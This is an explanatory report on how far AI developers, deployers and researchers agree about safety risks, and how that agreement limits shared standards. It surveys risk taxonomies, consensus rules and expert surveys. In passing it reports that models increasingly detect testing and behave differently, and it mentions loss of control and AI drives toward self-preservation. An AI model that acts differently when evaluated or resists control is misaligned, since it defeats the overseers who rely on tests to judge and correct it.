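# Whether the AI industry agrees on safety risks, and how disagreement limits shared standards

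## AI safety risks, the companies involved and how safety standards are made

AI safety risks are the ways artificial intelligence (AI) systems may harm people, property or society. A system can give a wrong answer that someone acts on, leak private data, treat one group of people worse than another, or help a criminal write malware. It may also escape the control of the people running it, though researchers are deeply divided about this possibility. People who accept that all these risks exist can still disagree about which matter most, how likely each one is, and when a company should act.

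In other industries, companies that face the same dangers usually end up with shared safety standards, which committees write and many organisations then follow. Committees have begun writing such standards for AI, but how far they can get depends partly on how much their members agree about the risks.

### Hazard, harm, risk and expected harm

Safety engineers distinguish between several words that people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Its entry *risk* (2013) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

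For example, a pharmacy chain might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The hazard is that the chatbot sometimes states the wrong dose. If a customer believes it and falls ill, the illness is the harm. Severity is how bad the illness is, from a day of nausea to liver failure. Risk combines severity with how often the harm occurs.

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one chatbot conversation in 100,000 makes a customer ill, for two days on average. A million conversations a year then produce ten cases and 20 days of illness. Suppose the same chatbot also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a widespread failure that causes 20,000 days of illness. The expected harm from that failure is also 20 days a year, though many people would worry about the two risks differently. Nobody can estimate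 the chance of the rare failure by counting cases. If one expert puts it at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, their figures for expected harm differ a thousandfold, even though they agree about the hazard and how bad the harm would be.

Agreement on the size of the risks would not settle whether an AI system is safe. Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that safety science usually treats a system as safe when it is free of *unacceptable* risk. There is no universal standard of acceptable risk. What counts as acceptable varies with the industry and the application, and involves a value judgement.

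### Developers, deployers and researchers

A developer builds AI models or systems. General-purpose developers build models usable for many tasks, and frontier developers are those whose general-purpose models are the most capable at a given time. Other developers specialise in one application or industry. A deployer uses an AI system in its own products or operations. Researchers work at developers, universities and government institutes, where they study what the systems do and what might go wrong. These categories can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, counts any organisation that adapts a model as a developer, so a hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own records and uses it would be both a developer and a deployer.

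A developer might sell the same language model to a hospital and a clothing retailer. The hospital uses it to summarise patient notes. A summary that leaves out an allergy can kill a patient, a leak exposes medical records, and tired doctors may stop checking the output. The retailer uses the model to answer questions about deliveries and returns. A wrong answer mostly costs the retailer a refund, and managers worry more about customers who talk the chatbot into discounts. If the retailer later uses the model to sort job applications, discrimination becomes its main concern, even though the model hasn't changed.

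The developer has customers of every kind, and one of them might be trying to make a weapon, a hazard that neither the hospital nor the retailer would meet in its own operations. Developers, in turn, can miss hazards that arise in a particular customer's operations. Bengio and colleagues note that use across so many sectors makes it very hard to test a model fully before release, or even to know everything that customers do with it.

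The hospital, the retailer and the developer could each name a different top risk without contradicting one another, because each is describing the risks it faces. Two parties disagree only when they judge the same risk in the same setting and reach different conclusions.

### Wide and narrow uses of "AI safety"

People use "AI safety" in two senses. The broad sense covers any harm from an AI system, including biased hiring, leaked medical records and wrong drug doses. The narrow sense centres on mass harm and loss of human control: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that act against the wishes of the people running them.

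Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe both the wide and narrow uses of "AI safety" within one community. Many safety researchers, they suggest, would accept the wide definition if asked, yet in practice the field often treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide use because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom policymakers treat as experts, and because they would rather judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits. Critics of the narrow use go further and argue that work on improbable catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out this "distraction argument".

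The case for a narrow definition of "AI safety" is partly political. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article in Semafor, argued that the people who guard against bioweapons should not also check whether image generators reflect ethnic diversity, because combining the two draws the weapons work into a toxic public dispute. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study replied in the same article that the broad meaning came first and that others were now trying to narrow it. Fearnley and Habli's history doesn't support either side very well, because traditional safety engineering dealt with harm to health, property and the environment, and systemic injustice and human extinction were both added later.

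Research papers show the division too. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Some of that gap follows from the definitions. The study gave each paper exactly one label and defined safety in the narrow sense, so a paper mainly about discrimination counted as an ethics paper.

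*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and classed 95.4% of the whole set as "disengagement". This doesn't necessarily mean the two fields are hostile, since a paper on a small technical problem has little reason to discuss the neighbouring field, and only 32 papers were classed as open confrontation. The study also found concerns that both fields share, including transparency and inadequate governance.

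How a public body defines AI safety determines what its staff work on. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, then prime minister Rishi Sunak gave it a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) linked the new name to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud does not fit the narrow meaning of safety well, which shows how loosely these labels are used. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, but his department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

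Bengio and colleagues similarly narrowed their 2026 report to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. They said they chose this focus because uncertainty is high at the frontier and other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, examine the other risks. Leaving a risk out of a programme of work does not necessarily mean doubting that it is real.

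### The MIT list of 24 risks

Comparing opinions on AI risk requires a common list of risks, and several studies use the one in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The project merged existing lists into a database, which it keeps updating. The database now holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 kinds of risk.

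| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
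| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races between developers or states; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from many AI systems interacting |

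A list like this is a risk taxonomy, which names and defines kinds of risk without ranking them. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and they define an AI risk loosely, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence. In the IEC's vocabulary, many of the entries are closer to hazards. Ranking them requires a separate study, such as the Delphi study (a survey of experts in several anonymous rounds) reported in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

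Each of the earlier documents covered only part of the merged list, on average 8 of the 24 risks, with a range from 1 to 20. Risks from interacting AI systems appeared in 7% of the documents and AI welfare in 3%. The documents also used the same terms differently. Some writers used "privacy" to mean that a model doesn't leak its training data, while others meant freedom from government surveillance, so two organisations could both promise to protect privacy and mean different things.

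The 24 risk categories are hard to rank because they include both causes and effects. Fraud harms a victim directly, while a race between developers harms people by making other failures more likely. Slattery and colleagues have also not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same categories.

### What a standard is and who writes it

According to HL7 UK, a health-data standards group, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use.

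An organisation can usually ignore a standard, whereas a state can punish those who break a law. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, such as the one 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The frameworks are company policies in which each developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each developer can change its own framework without a committee's consent.

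Standards often become law. In the usual American process, as O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe it, safety experts in industry converge on good practice, a private body turns some of it into a standard, and lawmakers then write a rule that refers to the standard. The European Union (EU) often works in the opposite order, passing a law in general terms and then asking standards bodies to fill in the detail. Members of a standards committee may therefore be drafting part of a future legal duty.

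The most established AI standards committee is SC 42, run jointly by ISO and the IEC, in which national delegations have equal votes. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. AI standards also come from the engineers' association IEEE, the International Telecommunication Union, which is a United Nations agency, and industry consortia, in which companies agree on specifications among themselves.

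O'Keefe and colleagues list among the system's weaknesses its slow procedures, documents that can cost hundreds of dollars each, and the risk of capture by industry, whose employees fill many of the seats. ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), which is a long time in AI. However, American antitrust law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, so rival developers can discuss safety there with less legal risk.

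The two kinds of standard that matter most for safety are process standards and performance standards. A process standard sets out how an organisation must manage risk, but not how safe the result must be. It might require the hospital to log every faulty summary and have a named doctor review the log each month. A performance standard sets a required result and a test for it, for instance that the summariser may omit no more than one allergy in 10,000 on a specified set of records. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that standards bodies had worked first on terminology and then on process, and had much less in place on testing and performance.

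All this depends on consensus, which has a formal definition. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013) takes it from a guide that ISO/IEC (2004) published and have since confirmed: "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition counts only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and the committee must also try to hear every party and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus "need not imply unanimity", according to a note in the entry.

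Under that definition, a major group of companies can block a text if it keeps objecting to a central clause, but a lone objector or someone who objects only once cannot. Members may also support the same clause for different reasons. A developer may accept a testing clause because it fears weapons misuse, and a hospital may accept it because it fears wrong doses. The clause can then pass even though the two still rank the risks differently.

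### From a judgement about risk to a standard

Getting from someone's view of a risk to a rule that binds a product takes roughly five steps. A committee on hospital note-summarisers might go through them like this:

1. **List the risks.** Members write down omitted allergies, invented diagnoses, leaks, and worse summaries for patients who speak little English.
2. **Choose which to cover.** They have time to deal properly with two of the four.
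3. **Set a threshold.** They fix the level at which a further safeguard, or a halt, becomes compulsory, say one omitted allergy in 10,000 summaries.
4. **Choose a test.** They decide which records to use, who runs the trial and what counts as an omission.
5. **Require a safeguard.** Above the threshold, a pharmacist must check every summary before a doctor sees it.

Members can easily agree on a list of risks, because they only have to accept that each one could happen, and a doubtful entry adds just one line. Choosing among those risks also depends on risk priority, which is how each member ranks a risk when time and money are short. To set a threshold, members have to reconcile their views on probability, severity and how much risk is tolerable. Frontier AI has no settled way of doing this. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating the decisions developers make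 before release about which risks to accept.

People who agree on a safety threshold may still distrust the test used to measure it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so there is good reason to doubt a good score. People may also disagree about who should pay for safeguards. For example, a hospital may want the developer to fix a model, while the developer may want the hospital to employ a pharmacist to check the model's output.

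A committee can also avoid some of these decisions by writing a process standard that tells each hospital to draw up its own list and set its own limit. With a performance standard, the members have to agree on a common threshold. This report therefore has to establish which steps require agreement for a given standard, and whether developers, deployers and researchers agree on them.

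## How agreement about risks is measured

People can agree about a risk in four ways: that it exists, how it ranks against other risks, how probable it is, and what somebody should do about it. Agreement on the first is weak evidence of agreement on the other three. A bank and a frontier developer may both accept that people could lose control of an AI system, but the bank may rank that risk last. An academic may also rank it last but put its probability at one in a million, where the bank would say one in 100. Two people who both say one in 100 may still disagree about what to do. Researchers can therefore find near-unanimity or deep division in the same group, depending on which kind of agreement they ask about.

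### Agreement on rank

Suppose a frontier developer, a bank and an academic each rank four risks, with 1 as the most important. (The rankings are invented.)

| Risk | Frontier developer | Bank | Academic | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Discrimination | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

All three accept that all four risks are real, yet each has a different first choice. Statisticians summarise how closely such rankings match with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1:

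W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of respondents, n is the number of risks, and S measures how far apart the rank sums are. S is the sum of the squared differences between each risk's rank sum and the average rank sum (7.5), so S = 0.25 + 6.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 9. With three respondents and four risks, W = (12 × 9) / (9 × 60) = 0.2. If all three respondents had given the same ranking, the rank sums would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, giving S = 45 and W = 1.

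*Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies*, a study for an app that helps people drink less, treats 0.1 as very weak agreement and 0.3 as weak. *Development and analysis of quality assessment tools* notes that there is no universal scale. Group size also matters, because three people who ranked the risks at random would average about 0.33. Our three agree less than we would expect by chance.

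That happens because the respondents form two camps. Real Statistics' *Basic Concepts* explains that a simple formula turns W into the average correlation between pairs of respondents, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly reversed ones. Here the average is −0.2, but the bank and the academic correlate at 0.8, while the developer correlates at −0.8 with the bank and −0.6 with the academic. Neither W alone nor the combined ranking shows this split. The combined ranking puts discrimination first because it has the lowest sum, although only the academic ranked it first.

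Real panels sometimes agree that items are important but rank them differently. In *An expert-informed framework of school conditions potentially supporting adolescent physical activity habits*, all 16 experts rated every item that made the final list 4 or 5 for importance, but W across the 34 candidate items was only 0.115. That value was statistically significant, which only means the rankings weren't completely random.

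### Tick lists, open questions, probabilities and Delphi rounds

In its basic form, W requires everyone to rank the same complete list, which is demanding for busy researchers when the list has 24 risks. Most of the evidence on agreement about AI risks comes from other methods, which tend to produce different kinds of results.

A tick list lets respondents choose as many risks as they like, so it tends to produce broad agreement. Respondents cannot tick a risk that the researchers left out. An open question such as "What one thing most worries you?" makes respondents name only one worry, so their answers tend to vary more.

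*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which asked the same people to tick harms on a list and to write down their single greatest worry. The use of data without consent was among the top three harms ticked, but about 1% mentioned training data as their greatest worry and 4% mentioned privacy. These results can both be right, since many people may recognise a harm that few of them consider the worst.

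Asking for a probability can distinguish people who think a disaster is barely possible from people who think it is likely, but only if they have the same disaster in mind. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how respondents divide their estimates between the two. The median answer in 2023 was 5% on most versions of the question. In the UCL survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. These figures are compatible, because a person can put the chance of such a disaster at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now.

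In a Delphi study, experts can revise their answers between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds on the 24 risks in the MIT list between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they showed the experts charts of the panel's ratings and the anonymous written reasons behind them. This feedback can resolve disagreements caused by misread definitions, but it can also move experts' ratings towards the middle of the panel's without persuading them. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* warns that a study which pushes for consensus may create an artificial one. Saeri and colleagues also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save them time, so an unchanged answer might reflect conviction or just a wish to finish.

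### When a panel counts as agreed

Researchers who report "consensus" have to choose a cut-off for how much agreement counts, and their choices vary widely. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus by a percentage of matching answers, most often 70%, 75% or 80%. An earlier review described in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found cut-offs from 20% to 100%.

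Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable each group is to a risk and how responsible it is for dealing with that risk. They counted the experts as agreeing if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) and more than 60% fell exactly on the median.

By itself, the 90% rule allows a lot of disagreement. Suppose 20 experts rate how vulnerable hospitals are to a risk. Seven choose 2 (minimally vulnerable), six choose 3 (moderately) and seven choose 4 (highly). The median is 3 and every answer is within one point of it, so the panel scores 100% on the first part of the rule, even though about a third of the experts see little vulnerability and another third see a lot. The second part reveals this split, because only 30% of the experts chose the median.

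The 60% rule is also easier to meet at the ends of the scale. A median of 5 requires more than half the panel to choose 5, which is already close to the 60% threshold. This may partly explain why the experts reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability items with a median of 5, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3.

Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to severity. They asked each expert to spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and then averaged the results. These averages reflect each expert's uncertainty, but they can hide a split between two camps. If 50 experts gave a catastrophe a 1% chance and another 50 gave it 41%, the mean would be 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 25%. No expert's answer would fall inside that interval. The interval measures only the precision of the mean, though people often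 mistake it for the spread of opinion. This problem is relevant here because Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply over how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes.

Two experts who both answer 10% may be thinking of different events, because a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad.

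### Who answers

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Suppose 10% of researchers consider loss of control the top risk, and they are twice as likely as other researchers to fill in a survey about AI. They would then make up about 18% of the respondents.

Response rates are also hard to compare, because surveys count responses differently. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. AI Impacts criticises the survey for a 4% response rate, which counts only the answers analysed, and compares it with 15% for its own 2023 survey, which counts everyone who entered any answer. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are about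 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 14% for AI Impacts. The AI Impacts rate is still higher, and AI Impacts paid its respondents while O'Donovan and colleagues did not.

The more serious criticism of the AI Impacts survey is that people worried about extinction are more eager to take part. Grace has a good reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few quit on seeing the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about those effects.

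This doesn't account for people who refuse on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions because many took the perspective of people who expect disaster. Grace knows of a few such cases and thinks they are rare. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. A higher response rate would not fix that, because those authors would still not be invited.

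The Delphi panel has its own selection problem. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through the two recruitment routes they could track, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered on a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Most experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most.

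Both large surveys sampled people who publish AI research, and 77% of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Few bank risk managers or hospital safety officers would appear in either survey, so they are weak evidence about what deployers think.

### Wording and coding

Small changes to a question can greatly change the answers. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median answer was 5% when respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million when they had to answer in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Yarrow Bouchard cites this result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

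AI Impacts doubts that the effect of question format undermines its own figures. Grace knows of only one study that found such a large effect, and argues that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. AI Impacts also gives different versions of its extinction question to randomly chosen groups, and in 2023 the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%. This suggests that small changes in wording make little difference, but every version asked for a percentage, so the comparison doesn't test other formats.

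Open questions avoid some of these problems, but someone has to sort the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues had 3,718 written answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. The team reduced these to 51 and then coded the rest by hand, giving each answer up to three categories. How finely a team divides the answers affects which worry ranks first. "Existential risk" has 3.4% of answers and "alignment and control" has 4.0%. Combining them could have given a share of up to 7.4%, slightly more than the share for jobs. The team could equally have merged "malicious use" with "misuse" and made that lead much larger.

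### The LEAP wording dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts to forecast AI progress. In one question, experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of what had happened. The average answer was 23%. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, stated this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, although the experts had not given a probability of rapid progress.

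Bouchard spotted the problem and compared it to an election forecast. A forecaster who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote might well put the candidate's chance of winning at 80%.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the report had mixed up three quantities: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will choose it. The main text described the chance of rapid progress, a footnote described the chance of the panel choosing "rapid", and the actual question asked for the share.

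An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ a good deal from their forecast of what the panel will choose. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance that it will choose "rapid" if progress is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The predicted share of the panel depends on how many panellists the expert expects to choose "rapid" in each case and on how the organisers score the forecasts. In titotal's example, the best answer is a little over a third of the panel under LEAP's scoring method and about a fifth under another common one.

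The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question, arguing that even if people in 2030 still disagree about whether progress was rapid, the institute can count the panel's votes and check which forecasters were right. They also pointed out that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the survey.

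The correction could not fix the answers, however, because nobody can now tell which experts were predicting votes and which were giving their own view of AI progress. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted to misreading the question, and others probably did too, since it came with three and a half pages of scenarios. titotal suggested first asking experts how likely they think each scenario is, then asking separately how they expect the panel to vote.

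Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that this might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

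## What AI researchers and engineers say worries them most

The UCL survey is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, collecting answers from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The 4,260 respondents reported working in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%). Most worked at universities or research organisations, and all had to answer in English.

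One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. These are the 16 most common categories:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (deliberate harm by criminals or others) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
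| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Performance (wrong answers, unreliability) | 4.0% |
| Regulation (too little, too much or badly designed) | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| "Black box" systems that nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The most common worry appears in only about one answer in nine. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, but it trails bias, in eighth place, by only 1.1 percentage points, or about 40 people, so the order in the lower half of the table means little.

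A safety standard could do little about some of these worries. Hype, public misunderstanding and regulation together account for up to 14.5% of answers, and they concern how people talk about AI or govern it. A committee would struggle to write a test for hype, though it can write one for biased or wrong output.

The researchers most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime from a list of harms, the same top three that the British public chose in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The two groups differed much more on how AI's benefits compare with its risks. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 57% and 28% of the public.

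### The 3% figure for existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is correct for the category they called "existential risk", but four other categories contain similar worries: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The five categories add up to 12%.

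That figure is an upper limit, because an answer saying that misaligned AI might kill everyone could count in two categories. By comparison, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of the four. If the five categories about advanced AI overlap to the same degree, about 11% of answers fall into at least one. They may well overlap more, since people often discuss alignment and extinction together.

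Some of these answers are not about catastrophe. One under "advanced AI" reads "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Another, under "alignment and control", is about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, a concern that could apply to a bank's lending system. The share of researchers whose main worry is a catastrophic loss of control is therefore probably between 3% and 12%. That is up to several times the headline figure, but still a small minority.

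Karanam, who did most of the coding, also concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Karanam still concludes that such fears are a small part of what researchers worry about.

The category "malicious use" is a bigger problem because, according to Karanam, few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular case. Someone who wrote "bad actors" could have been thinking of an engineered virus or of fake product reviews. The coded answers don't show how many of the roughly 390 people in this category had a catastrophe in mind.

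The survey would also have recorded 0% for extinction if all 3,718 people had considered it their second-greatest worry. AI Impacts avoided this problem in its 2023 survey by asking 2,778 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half of the scenarios were substantially or extremely concerning to more than half of the respondents. Each scenario drew that level of concern from at least a third of respondents, according to AI Impacts.

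The researchers in these surveys therefore share many concerns but disagree widely about which risk worries them most. The shared concerns may matter more for a standard, because a committee member who ranks a risk fifth can still vote for a clause about it. The disagreement starts to matter if the committee has time for only two clauses and must choose which risks to cover.

### Employers and beliefs about AGI

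O’Donovan and colleagues tested whether some groups of researchers were more likely than others to name a particular worry. These are the main differences they report:

| Worry | Group | Share | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Work at companies | 7% | Work at universities | 4% |
| Jobs | Work at companies | 9% | Work at universities | 7% |
| Environment | Work at companies | 0% | Work at universities | 2% |
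| Existential risk or alignment | Think AGI is inevitable | 5% | Do not | 1% |
| Hype | Think AGI is inevitable | 2% | Do not | 10% |
| Privacy | Think AGI is inevitable | 5% | Do not | 2% |
| Bias | Women | 8% | Men | 4% |

The differences between company and university researchers are small. Company researchers were about three percentage points more likely to name hype and two points more likely to name jobs. The gap on jobs may be due to chance. With about 50 categories and five ways of dividing the respondents, around a dozen comparisons could pass the usual statistical test by luck. The gaps on hype and the environment would each arise by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries, but O'Donovan and colleagues give no such figure for jobs. Karanam adds that about the same share of researchers in both groups named existential risk.

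Most of the disagreement about what matters most is therefore among people with the same kind of employer. A committee made up entirely of company researchers would disagree nearly as much as a mixed one. Researchers at companies and universities also gave similar answers to some policy questions. For example, 43% in industry and 47% in academia said developers should need explicit permission from creators to train on their text or images. But company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI.

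These results provide little evidence about frontier developers, because "companies" here means any firm whose staff publish AI papers. A researcher at a small firm that makes crop-monitoring software would count the same as one at OpenAI.

Respondents' worries varied more with their beliefs about AGI than with their employers. AGI is inevitable according to 51% of respondents, while 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed, although O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define the term. Those who thought AGI inevitable were about five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment, and about a fifth as likely to name hype. People who doubt that AGI will arrive have good reason to see warnings about it as hype. Even among those who thought it inevitable, about 95% named a worry other than existential risk or alignment.

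The same people were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and to think its benefits outweigh its risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). Yet they also named existential risk more often. This may be partly because the group contains both enthusiasts and worriers, but many researchers are both. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

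O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a study in which Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists by their views of AI's risks and benefits. The largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were straightforwardly positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the public, 21.2% saw both high risks and high benefits and 25.3% were sceptical.

A researcher's optimism is a poor guide to whether they would support safeguards. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public, yet both groups wanted more regulation. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. These answers are encouraging for anyone who wants shared standards, but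 a committee would still have to decide what "more" regulation and an "acceptable" balance mean.

### AI as a tool or as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 graduate students, published authors and professionals to find the beliefs behind the split over catastrophic risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers tended to fall into two clusters.

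People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risk. People in the second cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want to build AGI later or not at all.

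| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
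| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

These averages come from very few people. Field's table doesn't give group sizes, but every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7 and every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that the groups had 7 and 14 people. The percentages for each career fit a total of 86 respondents, 57 of them academics, rather than the full 111. In a group of seven, one safety researcher answering 5 instead of 1 would have raised the average by 0.57.

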